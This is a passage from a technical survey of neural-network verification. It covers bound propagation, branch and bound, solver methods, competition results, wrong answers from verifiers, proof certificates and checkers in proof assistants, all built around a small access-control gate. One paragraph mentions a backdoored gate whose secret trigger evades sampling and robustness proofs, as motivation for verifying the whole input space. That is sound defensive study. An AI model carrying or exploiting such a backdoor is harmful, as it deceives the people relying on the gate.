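y ≤ 1/2 − α(s − r) − (1 − t) ≤ 1/2 − α.

Any slope of at least 1/2 proves denial, and a slope of 1 gives a bound of −1/2, which is the exact maximum. One calculation therefore replaces the last three boxes in the table. But if the verifier drops the constraint s − r ≥ 1 and keeps only the full box, s − r can be as low as −3, and the bound becomes 1/2 + 3α. The best slope is then 0, which gives a bound of 0.5 again.

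So the best slope depends on the question. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. A poor search loosens the bound but, in exact arithmetic, never makes it wrong, because the inequality holds for every slope from 0 to 1.

VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format for stating properties, could not express a linear constraint such as s − r ≥ 1 until version 2.0, released in 2026. A workaround is to rewrite the network's first layer so that it takes the difference d = s − r as an input in place of s. The first neuron becomes h₁ = ReLU(d), the constraint becomes the range d ≥ 1, and even interval propagation proves denial.

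Linear relaxation loses precision in the gap between the two lines. For z in [−3, 3], the upper line is at 1.5 when z = 0, where ReLU is 0. These gaps add up in deep networks. For the step function g, with z = r − s, the upper line for the left term is 2(z + 3)/3. Subtracting the right term's lower line, with slope 2/3, gives an upper bound of 2 on g. This is better than the 4 from interval propagation but above the true maximum of 1, and the larger gate still has no proof.

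Verifiers represent sets of values in different ways. PyRAT and CORA use *zonotopes*, which express each value as a sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so terms with a common origin can cancel. NNV and nnenum use *star sets*, which add linear constraints on such unknowns.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can use *branch and bound*, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. It discards the cases whose bound proves the property and divides the others again. The verifier usually also searches for a counterexample along the way, since finding one ends the work.

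One way to divide the problem is to split the range of an input feature, as in the table of four boxes. Splitting was easy there because the inputs were whole numbers. For real r and s, 45 squares with sides of 1/4 are enough to cover the region s − r ≥ 1 and prove that the gate denies every input in it. In each square, s − r is at least 1/2 and y is at most 0. However, no finite number of boxes can prove that the gate denies every input with s − r ≥ 1/2, although it does. Some box of positive width always crosses the line s − r = 1/2 and contains inputs that the gate allows. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of features. Halving the range of every feature makes 32 boxes for five features and 2⁶⁴ for 64.

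The other way is to split on the state of a neuron. For the step function, we split on the sign of z. If z ≥ 0, both neurons are on and g = (z + 1) − z = 1. If z ≤ 0, the right neuron is off, and the upper line for the left one never exceeds 1. So g is at most 1 in both cases, and this single split proves that the final neuron of the larger gate is 0 whenever t = 0. The same split would not help interval propagation, which still does not account for the cancellation when z ≥ 0 and gives an upper bound of 4.

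Splitting on neurons makes the method complete in exact arithmetic, because once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear and a linear program settles the case. Splitting n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so speed depends on tight bounds and on choosing the right neurons to split. An extension called β-CROWN uses multipliers, similar to the 1 and 4 in the linear example, to include each split's condition in the bound. Graphics processors can bound many cases at once.

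The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these techniques. Its developers also added a step, described by Zhou and colleagues, that uses linear constraints to shrink boxes before splitting them further. For example, s − r ≥ 1 implies that r is at most 2 and s is at least 1. In their entry in the competition report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers say this step cuts running time by more than half on stability proofs for neural controllers.

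### Mixed-integer programming

Linear programming becomes exact for ReLU networks if some variables may take only whole-number values. For each neuron whose state is uncertain, one adds a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, together with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The inequalities force h = z if δ = 1 and h = 0 if δ = 0. The user gives a solver these inequalities and the limits on the inputs, and asks it to maximize y. The solver returns the maximum and an input that attains it.

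This approach suits access control because the features themselves can be whole-number variables. Suppose t = 1 and the precondition is s − r ≥ 0.1. If r and s are real numbers, the gate's score can reach 0.4, so the property is false. If they are declared as whole numbers, s − r must be at least 1, and the maximum score is −0.5. A mixed-integer solver can therefore prove the gate's theorem without first rewriting the precondition as s − r ≥ 1.

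The formulation is exact, though solvers normally work with rounded numbers, and solving it can take a long time. These solvers also use branch and bound, starting by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. With that relaxation, the four inequalities describe the triangle between the upper line from CROWN and ReLU itself. Tighter values of l and u make the triangle smaller and leave fewer cases to try. α,β-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks, therefore computes these limits with α-CROWN first.

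### SMT solving

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. The user describes a counterexample as a list of constraints, and the solver either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which adapts the simplex method of linear programming to ReLU networks. Marabou is its successor.

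Reluplex treats the input and output of each neuron as separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU between them. For the running gate, the query might be whether any input gives s − r ≥ 1, t = 1 and y > 0. The linear constraints alone have a solution, such as r = 0, s = 1, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and y = 1/2. But h₁ should equal ReLU(s − r) = 1. Raising h₁ to 1 lowers y to −1/2, which violates y > 0, and lowering s − r to 0 violates s − r ≥ 1. When repairs of this kind keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, with the neuron on or off. If it is on, h₁ is at least 1 and y cannot be positive. If it is off, s − r is at most 0, which violates s − r ≥ 1. Neither case has a solution, so no counterexample exists.

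With this lazy approach, many neurons may never need a split. It loses no precision in exact arithmetic, but the number of splits can still grow exponentially. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds *clause learning*, a technique from logic solvers. If it finds that a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. NeuralSAT uses bound propagation to find the contradictions, so SMT solving and branch and bound are no longer clearly distinct.

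### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is the standard test for verifiers on small decision functions. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, about 13,000 parameters and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The network recommends the advisory with the smallest output. Katz and colleagues used these networks to test the Reluplex verifier.

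The networks come with ten properties that have the same form as policy soundness. One requires that a network never advise an aircraft that it is "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying toward it. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

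When researchers first posed these problems, solution times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem. In both 2025 and 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, including α,β-CROWN both times. In 2026, PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs.

Two simple entries from 2026 show how much each technique contributes. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal verifier, searched for counterexamples using gradients, then ran CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate used only interval propagation but split the inputs, and proved 85. On networks with five inputs, splitting made up for much cruder bounds. Five of the tools that combined tighter bounds with splitting, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, proved all 139.

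### How far the tools reach

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew. The main track had 16 sets of problems and the extended track had nine. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, there were 13 tools, with 24 sets in the main track and six in the extended one. The following table gives the number of main-track problems that each tool solved, by a proof or a counterexample:

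| Tool | 2025 (of 2,699) | 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | did not compete | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 1,776 |

The counts leave out answers that the organizers marked as wrong. The two years are not directly comparable because the organizers changed the problems. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

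These totals depend heavily on one set, SafeNLP, which has 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers. Without it, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the main track in 2026, Vibecheck 88%, NeuralSAT 73% and PyRAT 71%. The networks in the competition range from small fully connected ones to large image classifiers and transformers:

| Set (2026) | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
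|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | safety of controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| SafeNLP | sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| MalBeWare | malware classification | 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| ViT | images, with small transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
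| Tiny ImageNet | images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 35 |
| VGG16 | images | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel vary, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state. α,β-CROWN's developers had also removed the easiest transformer problems in advance.

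The difficulty also depends on how the function is written, as the two versions of the running gate showed. The networks in one competition set, ReluSplitter, were deliberately rewritten to compute the same function with more neurons whose state is uncertain. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in this set, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

Even the best tool, α,β-CROWN, leaves some problems unsolved. Konstantin Kaulen ran it on 60,000 problems about six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it ran out of time on 5% of all the problems and on 14% of those for one network.

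### Proofs around samples and proofs over the whole input space

Many of the problems in the competition are about small regions of inputs. The property is usually *robustness*, meaning that all inputs within a given distance of a chosen input receive the same decision. Interest in robustness goes back to a finding by Szegedy and colleagues, recounted in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), that even the most accurate image classifiers could change their answer when someone altered an image imperceptibly. A typical image-classifier problem in the competition is to determine whether slight changes to any or all pixels of one test image can change its classification.

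A robustness proof covers infinitely many inputs, but they all lie close to one sample. Proving robustness around a billion random identifiers would almost certainly miss the secret pattern in the backdoored gate, just as testing those identifiers would. SafeNLP has a similar limit. Each proof covers a box drawn around vectors computed from generated variations of a sentence. It doesn't cover a sentence whose vector falls outside that box.

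Robustness can even conflict with policy soundness, because it requires the same decision on nearby inputs when the policy may require different ones. For example, the request r = 1, s = 1 and t = 1 is permitted. If each feature varies by up to 0.1, h₁ is at most 0.2 and h₂ at most 0.1, so y is at least 0.2 and the gate allows every input in the region, which proves robustness. But the region contains r = 0.9 and s = 1.1, which the policy forbids if it applies to real numbers.

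A proof of policy soundness must cover every forbidden input. Of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve comes closest to requiring this. Its networks include a controller and a model of the system it controls, and the property must hold for every state within fixed limits. The property holds in six of the 12 problems and fails in the other six. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all 12, but SuperSimple, without splitting, proved none of the six where the property holds. The ACAS Xu properties are less comprehensive because each covers a large region of flight situations but not all of them.

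None of the 30 sets in 2026 is about access control, so the evidence for a gate must come from networks of similar shape. Ladner and colleagues list seven sets whose networks all have at most six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 429 of the 430 problems in these sets, although some of the networks have millions of parameters. A gate with a handful of numeric features, like the running example, should therefore be easy to verify. A gate with many yes-or-no attributes is more like the networks that encode logical formulas. The tools could solve all of the problems on those networks, but the largest network has only 100 variables, and an organization's access policy may depend on thousands of attributes.

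## Why is a verifier's answer not yet a proof?

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. Most verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers, so a mathematically valid upper bound can come out slightly too low when computed. Proving the verifier correct is rarely practical. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool such as Marabou, a complex library that runs on several platforms.

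### Wrong answers in the 2025 competition

The annual verifier competition gives a rough idea of how often verifiers are wrong. Nobody knows the right answer to most of its problems in advance, so the organizers use counterexamples to settle disagreements. A tool that answers "violated" must supply an input, and the organizers run the network on it. If the input breaks the property, every tool that answered "holds" was wrong. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

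In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ran into a problem that they had not seen in earlier competitions. The same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results twice. The exact rule, which decided the official ranking, accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property on the organizers' machine. The tolerant rule also accepts one that misses by up to 10⁻⁶. The following table gives the number of main-track answers that were wrong under each rule, including "violated" answers without a valid counterexample:

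| Tool | Exact rule | Tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The total number of errors rises from 62 to 495. All 433 additional errors are "holds" answers, since each tool has the same number of accepted "violated" answers under both rules. Some of the 433 may be right, because an input that comes within a millionth of violating a property doesn't refute it. The running gate would not cause this kind of dispute, because its score on every forbidden whole-number request is at least 1/2 below zero, which is 500,000 times the tolerance.

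SobolBox accounts for most of the errors. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and answers "holds" if none of them breaks the property, without trying to prove it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Under the exact rule, 1,122 of them still counted as correct, compared with 1,074 for PyRAT, which computes actual bounds. Scoring by counterexamples therefore gives an unproven answer the same credit as a proof if no counterexample is found.

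The clean records of α,β-CROWN and nnenum are encouraging, but a wrong "holds" answer goes unnoticed whenever no tool finds a counterexample. Such errors are especially hard to detect on some problem sets, such as the transformer set, whose developers removed most of the problems with counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

### Test problems with known answers

A better test uses problems whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino created the networks that encode logical formulas for this purpose. He knew which formulas had a solution, so the test reveals a wrong answer in either direction, even if all the tools agree.

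In SoundnessBench, another set from the 2025 competition, every property is false. The α,β-CROWN team created it by planting counterexamples that gradient search has trouble finding. Any "holds" answer therefore points to a bug. For a security gate, this kind of error is the dangerous one because the verifier would certify a gate that lets in forbidden requests.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built networks whose properties hold. One of their constructions adds up differences of the form ReLU(z + b) − ReLU(z + c), where b is greater than c. Each difference is never negative, because ReLU never decreases. The step function in the larger version of the gate has this form, with b = 1 and c = 0, but interval propagation gave it a lower bound of −3. A verifier that treats the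 two neurons separately may therefore have difficulty proving a property that a person can prove in one line.

The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 of these problems. Marabou wrongly answered "violated" on five, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave no wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN proved the most properties, 193. Many of the errors came from numerical tolerances. For example, some verifiers failed when the tested region extended 99.9% of the way to where the network's decision changes.

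Some of the known answers are more certain than others. For 31 of the problems, the researchers computed that distance with a mixed-integer solver, which is itself a large program. For another 22, whose networks use polynomials in place of ReLU, they searched from 50 random starting points for an input that changes the decision, and kept the problem if they found none.

Troxell and colleagues found a more serious bug when they tested networks whose properties were false. A specification can describe a violation as a list of alternatives, and a verifier should answer "holds" only after ruling out every one. In one popular open-source verifier, which the paper does not name, a preliminary step appeared to return only the result for the last alternative. For the running policy, a violation is an allowed request with either t = 0 or s − r ≥ 1. If a faulty gate checked roles correctly but ignored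 the second factor, a verifier with this bug could find a violation with t = 0, then rule out s − r ≥ 1 and answer "holds". The developers have since fixed the bug.

### A certificate for the running gate

A "violated" answer comes with a counterexample as evidence. For a "holds" answer, a verifier can output a *certificate*, which is data that a much simpler program can use to confirm the answer.

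For linear constraints, the certificate is a list of multipliers. Consider the claim that the running gate denies every request with s − r ≥ 1. A counterexample would have to satisfy all five conditions in the table below. The conditions on h₁ and h₂ hold because ReLU(z) is never less than z and never less than 0. The right-hand column moves the variables to one side:

| Condition | Rewritten |
|---|---|
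| y > 0 | −y < 0 |
| y = 1/2 − h₁ − h₂ | y + h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1/2 |
| h₁ ≥ s − r | s − r − h₁ ≤ 0 |
| h₂ ≥ 0 | −h₂ ≤ 0 |
| s − r ≥ 1 | r − s ≤ −1 |
| **Sum** | 0 < −1/2 |

When we add the five lines, every variable cancels and a false statement remains. Therefore, no request can satisfy all five conditions, so the gate has no counterexample with s − r ≥ 1.

In this example, we multiplied each line by 1 before adding. Other problems need other multipliers, and finding them is the verifier's job. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the general definition. Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables, including the values of the neurons. A *Farkas certificate* is a vector λ of fractions such that

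λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = 0,  λᵀb < 0.

A checker must confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the constant left over is below zero. (The definition uses ≤ throughout, so y > 0 becomes y ≥ 0 and the sum above becomes 0 ≤ −1/2, which is also false.) Farkas' lemma guarantees that a certificate exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Gokavarapu proves that a certificate never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. The example has five variables and uses five multipliers.

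The remaining forbidden requests have t = 0. For these, the conditions y > 0, h₁ + h₂ + y = 1/2, h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 1 − t and t ≤ 0 again add up to the contradiction 0 < −1/2. So two certificates with five multipliers each are enough to prove policy soundness for whole-number requests.

A solver that works with rounded numbers may produce slightly inaccurate multipliers. If the multiplier for the h₁ line came out as 0.999999, the sum would contain a leftover term of 10⁻⁶(h₁ − s + r), and a checker that follows the definition would reject the certificate. Gokavarapu proposes letting the solver round internally but export its multipliers as fractions, which are then checked in exact arithmetic. A rounding error can still prevent the user from getting a proof, but it cannot make the checker accept a false one. The network's weights can also be represented exactly, because every finite floating-point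 number is a fraction. The paper supports the proposal with theorems and worked examples.

### From certificates to proof trees

The two certificates for the running gate use only lower bounds on the neurons, which hold whether a neuron is on or off. Other proofs have to treat the two states separately, including the proof for the larger gate, which is built from the step function g. When t = 0, this gate allows a request only if g > 3/2. In the linear relaxation, g can be as large as 2, so the relaxation has no Farkas certificate.

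Splitting on the left neuron solves the problem. Let z = r − s, p = ReLU(z + 1) and q = ReLU(z), so that g = p − q.

- If the left neuron is on, p = z + 1. Since q ≥ z, it follows that g ≤ 1. Adding these conditions to g > 3/2 gives 0 < −1/2.
- If the left neuron is off, p = 0. Since q ≥ 0, it follows that g ≤ 0. Adding these conditions to g > 3/2 gives 0 < −3/2.

A *proof tree* records this argument. Its root is the original problem, each branching point is a split, and each leaf holds a certificate. The checker confirms that each split is on a neuron in the network and covers both of its states, then checks the certificate at every leaf. These checks don't depend on why the verifier chose those splits or how it found the multipliers.

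The previous section split on the right neuron instead, which requires an extra step. If that neuron is off, then z ≤ 0, so z + 1 ≤ 1 and therefore p ≤ 1. This last step relies on how ReLU works, so it can't come from adding linear constraints alone. A proof tree can store such a step as a *lemma* with its own justification. Lemmas let a verifier avoid many splits but make the checker more complicated.

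In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof trees to Marabou. They knew of no earlier verifier that could justify a "holds" answer in this way. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the problem. The competition did not require certificates in 2025, but its organizers named this as a long-term goal.

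### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, and nobody has proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a second checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. This checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a proof tree, the constraints at the root have no solution.

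The proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, a valid certificate shows that the lines add up to a false one. A solution would make every line true, and true lines can't add up to a false one, so no solution exists. At a split, the neuron must be on or off, so any solution there would also solve one of the two cases below it. If neither case has a solution, neither does the split. This argument needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma. The harder half, that a certificate exists whenever the constraints have no solution, affects whether the verifier can produce a proof but not whether the checker is sound.

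The researchers compared the two checkers on proofs about a small collision-avoidance network and a robot controller:

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time, original checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time, verified checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

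Both checkers accepted every proof. The verified checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the answer, although checking a certificate is usually faster than finding the answer. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and slow data structures are responsible, and they expect better data structures to help. Half a minute is acceptable for a gate that needs checking only when its weights or policy change.

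Size is a more serious limit. The comparison left out 50 of the 506 proofs because they were 5 megabytes or larger. It was also run with Marabou's ReLU lemmas turned off. The checker can process these lemmas, but the soundness theorem does not yet cover them, and Marabou needs them for larger problems.

The theorem also takes the constraints at the root as given. Marabou produces them from the network and the property, and they include limits on the hidden neurons calculated by bound propagation. If one of those limits were too tight, the constraints might have no solution even though the network had a counterexample, and the checker would accept the proof. For some problems, Marabou reached its answer during preprocessing and produced no proof.

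### Making the proofs smaller

Proof trees for larger networks can be very large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues found in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) that Marabou's proofs about ACAS Xu averaged about 302,000 sets of multipliers, counting both leaves and lemmas. Marabou stores every lemma it derives, including many that the final proof never uses.

Their method works backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas its certificate depends on, then looks for lemmas the certificate doesn't need. Suppose that in the first example for the running gate, t is at most 0.8, and the verifier has derived the lemma h₂ ≥ 0.2. The lines add up to 0 < −0.7 with this lemma and to 0 < −0.5 with the original bound h₂ ≥ 0. Both are contradictions, so the lemma can be removed.

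Across six sets of problems, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it made verification up to 20% slower. For ACAS Xu, the average time to check a proof fell from 66 seconds to 8.

The original proof-producing version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 16 gigabytes. Removing unused lemmas, without further searching for dispensable ones, eliminated these failures, but 29 problems then exceeded the five-hour time limit. The two versions with the further search ran out of memory on 11 and 20 problems. At best, then, Marabou solved 151 of the 180 problems while producing proofs. Three tools in the 2025 competition solved all 180 under a much shorter time limit, but they did not have to supply certificates. Certificates do not explain the whole difference, because the tools also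 use different algorithms and some run on graphics processors.

Isac and colleagues checked the smaller proofs with Marabou's original checker. The proofs are smaller entirely because lemmas were removed, and the experiments with the verified checker used proofs without ReLU lemmas. A proof about a network the size of ACAS Xu therefore still depends on a checker that nobody has proved correct, unless Marabou can produce the proof without those lemmas. The next section covers TorchLean, which brings certificate checking into Lean.

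### Proving the verifier's rules

Another approach is to prove once that a verifier's rules are sound and then rely on them for every network. For example, CROWN bounds an uncertain ReLU neuron, whose input z can range from a negative l to a positive u, between the lines αz and u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower bound holds because α is between 0 and 1, so αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. The upper line equals ReLU at z = l and z = u. ReLU is convex, so it can't rise above that line in between. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it covers every such neuron in any network.

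ConstraintFlow is a small programming language that automates such proofs. A designer specifies how a verifier computes bounds for each kind of operation, and an automatic procedure uses an SMT solver to check that these bounds always enclose the true values. Its 2025 successor, ProveSound, extends the check to networks of any architecture.

Proving the rules adds nothing to the verifier's running time, and the proof doesn't grow with the number of splits. But it covers only the rules as the designer wrote them, usually for real numbers. The user still has to trust the SMT solver that checked the rules, the code that applies them, the rounding in that code, and the search that combines the results. In the bug with the list of alternatives, no rule for computing bounds was wrong, so a proof of the rules would not have revealed the bug. A certificate would have exposed it, because no valid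 certificate exists for an alternative that has a counterexample.

With a certificate, the user can ignore how the verifier works. They must still trust the translation of the network and the policy into constraints, and either the checker or the proof assistant in which someone proved the checker sound. But every new network or policy needs a new certificate, which may be too large to produce. Neither approach deals with rounding in the network itself, since both treat the network as a function on real numbers.

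Certificates are the better fit for a gate as small as the running example. Its constraints are few enough to state directly in a proof assistant, which removes the need to trust a separate translation program. Lean's `linarith` tactic already works this way for linear arithmetic. It searches for multipliers like those in the table above and uses them to build a proof, which the kernel then checks.

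## What has been proved about neural networks inside proof assistants?

A proof assistant can only check a theorem about a network if the network is defined in the assistant's language. The gate used as the running example can be defined in one line, which the Lean theorem in the first section includes in full. A trained network usually starts as a file of weights from a machine-learning library. Someone has to translate that file into the proof assistant's language, and the theorem is then about the translated network.

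### A trained network in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell wrote two Isabelle definitions of feed-forward networks, whose connections form no loops. One treats a network as a graph of neurons, like a textbook diagram, and the other treats it as a sequence of layers, like the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The layered definition has a list version, which suits proofs about a particular network, and a matrix version, which suits proofs about networks in general. Brucker and Stell proved that the list and matrix versions compute the same function, and that the graph and layered definitions agree on every network that both can represent.

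A single command reads a network exported from TensorFlow, defines it in Isabelle and proves that it is well formed. One example network classifies 2 × 2 pixel images as showing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. Each pixel is a number from 0 (white) to 1 (black). Instead of ReLU, the 16 hidden neurons use a step function that outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise.

The main lemma replaces the whole network with a short formula. The output depends on the pixels only through the sum

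q = 2x₃ + 4x₂ + 8x₁ + 16x₀.

The network reports a line if q is above 5 and at most 7, or in one of three similar ranges, and otherwise reports no line. From this formula, Brucker and Stell proved that exactly one of the three outputs is 1 for any four real numbers as input, so the decision is never ambiguous. They also proved that the network recognizes each of the four possible lines when every pixel is within 0.04 of pure black or white. The limit could not be much higher, because for the line with x₃ and x₂ black, an error of 0.05 in the two white pixels could raise q to 7.2, and the network would miss the line.

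The second result is a robustness theorem about four small boxes of inputs, which exclude most images. If x₁ is 0.75 and the other pixels are white, q is 6 and the network reports a line although there is only one grey pixel. The network therefore violates a requirement like policy soundness, such as "report a line only if two pixels are dark", even though all the published lemmas are true.

The code that reads the TensorFlow file is part of the trusted base. To check it, Brucker and Stell proved that the Isabelle network reproduces TensorFlow's predictions on a set of test inputs to within a millionth. This would catch a gross error in the import, but it doesn't cover other inputs. The import also runs in a mode named `eval`, Isabelle's usual name for running generated code, so the code generator probably belongs in the trusted base too.

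### One graph for running and proving

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the translation by letting users define, train and run a network in Lean itself. TorchLean turns the network into a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. Each operation has one mathematical definition, which Lean can apply to real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals. For the running gate, the nodes would compute s − r and 1 − t, apply ReLU to each, and combine the results into y.

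The most important theorem for a gate is about interval bound propagation. If every input lies in its box, and the box at every other node follows from the boxes of the nodes that feed it, then the true value at every node lies in its box. The proof goes through the graph in order, so the boxes that feed a node have been proved correct before the proof reaches that node. The theorem covers any network built from the supported operations, whatever its weights.

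The library also includes more general theorems. One is that the method for computing gradients is exact over the real numbers, and another is that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Neither theorem constrains what a particular gate does. George and colleagues also proved that converting a program into a graph preserves its meaning, but only for a restricted class of programs, and they leave the general case to future work.

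TorchLean can also check bounds that an outside program found. The checker recomputes each node's box from the boxes before it and rejects any claimed box that is tighter than the one it recomputed. When t = 0 in the running gate, the recomputed upper bound on y is −1/2. The checker would accept a claimed bound of 0, which is looser and still proves denial, but reject a claimed bound of −1.

For CROWN bounds, a certificate can also mark a neuron as on or off, but the checker accepts this only if the neuron's interval already proves it. The checker therefore cannot directly replay the larger gate's proof tree, which splits on a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 4. The proof would have to split the input region into smaller boxes instead. The certificate format allows this, but the checker must then also confirm that the boxes cover the whole region.

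The published experiments are small. In one, a linear classifier with ten outputs and no hidden layer classifies 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. It was correct on 349 of 360 test images. For 318 images, the checker certified that changing every pixel by up to 0.02 could not change the answer. The check compares the lowest possible value of the winning output with the highest possible value of each other output. Bounding the differences between outputs instead would be exact for a linear classifier, so some of the uncertified images may also be robust.

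The other experiment used 30 problems about fully connected networks that read handwritten digits, in the format of the verifier competition:

| Method | Program that computed the bounds | Properties established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | outside program, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
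| α-CROWN | outside program, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 s |

Interval propagation has the most complete soundness proof, but it settled none of the problems. Better slopes supplied from outside saved time but settled no further problems. George and colleagues trust the graphics processor's results only after the Lean checker has replayed them.

### What "Lean-verified" means

George and colleagues describe the checked results in this table as Lean-verified. Here the term means that a program written in Lean ran and returned "safe", which is weaker than Lean's kernel accepting a theorem about each network. For speed, the program computed the bounds with Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers. Compiled code outside the logic carries out this arithmetic, so the kernel cannot recompute a bound or confirm that it is below zero.

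Turning that answer into a theorem also requires a kernel-checked proof that the program accepts this network and property, and a soundness theorem for the arithmetic the program used. The interval theorem doesn't automatically carry over from real numbers to rounded ones. George and colleagues' stress tests include an addition for which ordinary rounding produces an interval that doesn't contain the exact result. No Lean proof rules out an error in the six CROWN results, though this example doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

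The project's current documentation, LeanDojo's *TorchLean*, is more careful on this point. It distinguishes a checker accepting a certificate from a semantic guarantee, which also needs the checker's soundness theorem and its hypotheses. A Lean proof also needs kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate. The documentation describes a newer feature that captures a network from the machine-learning library PyTorch and checks the resulting graph. These checks don't prove that the graph matches the original Python program, so the translation problem returns for imported networks.

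One remedy is to use arithmetic whose definition is visible to the kernel. TorchLean includes a model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, defined bit by bit in Lean, but it is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage of the search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this model. At that rate, computing bounds for even a modest image classifier would be impractical.

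A small gate with simple weights doesn't need floating-point numbers. Doubling the output makes every bound in the four-box proof for the running gate a whole number, and Lean's kernel can compute with whole numbers. The step that TorchLean skips for speed would take almost no time here.

### A proved robustness check

The Imandra checker in the previous section comes with a proof about the checker itself, covering every certificate it could read. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did the same for a faster kind of robustness check in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier uses an SMT solver to prove that code meets its specification. Dafny has no small kernel to check each step, so its trusted base is larger than Lean's.

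The method depends on how quickly the network's output can change. A number L is a *Lipschitz constant* of a function f if, for all inputs u and v,

|f(v) − f(u)| ≤ L‖v − u‖,

where ‖v − u‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs. For a classifier, the certifier computes a constant Lᵢⱼ for the difference between each pair of outputs i and j. If output j wins at input v, the certifier checks that

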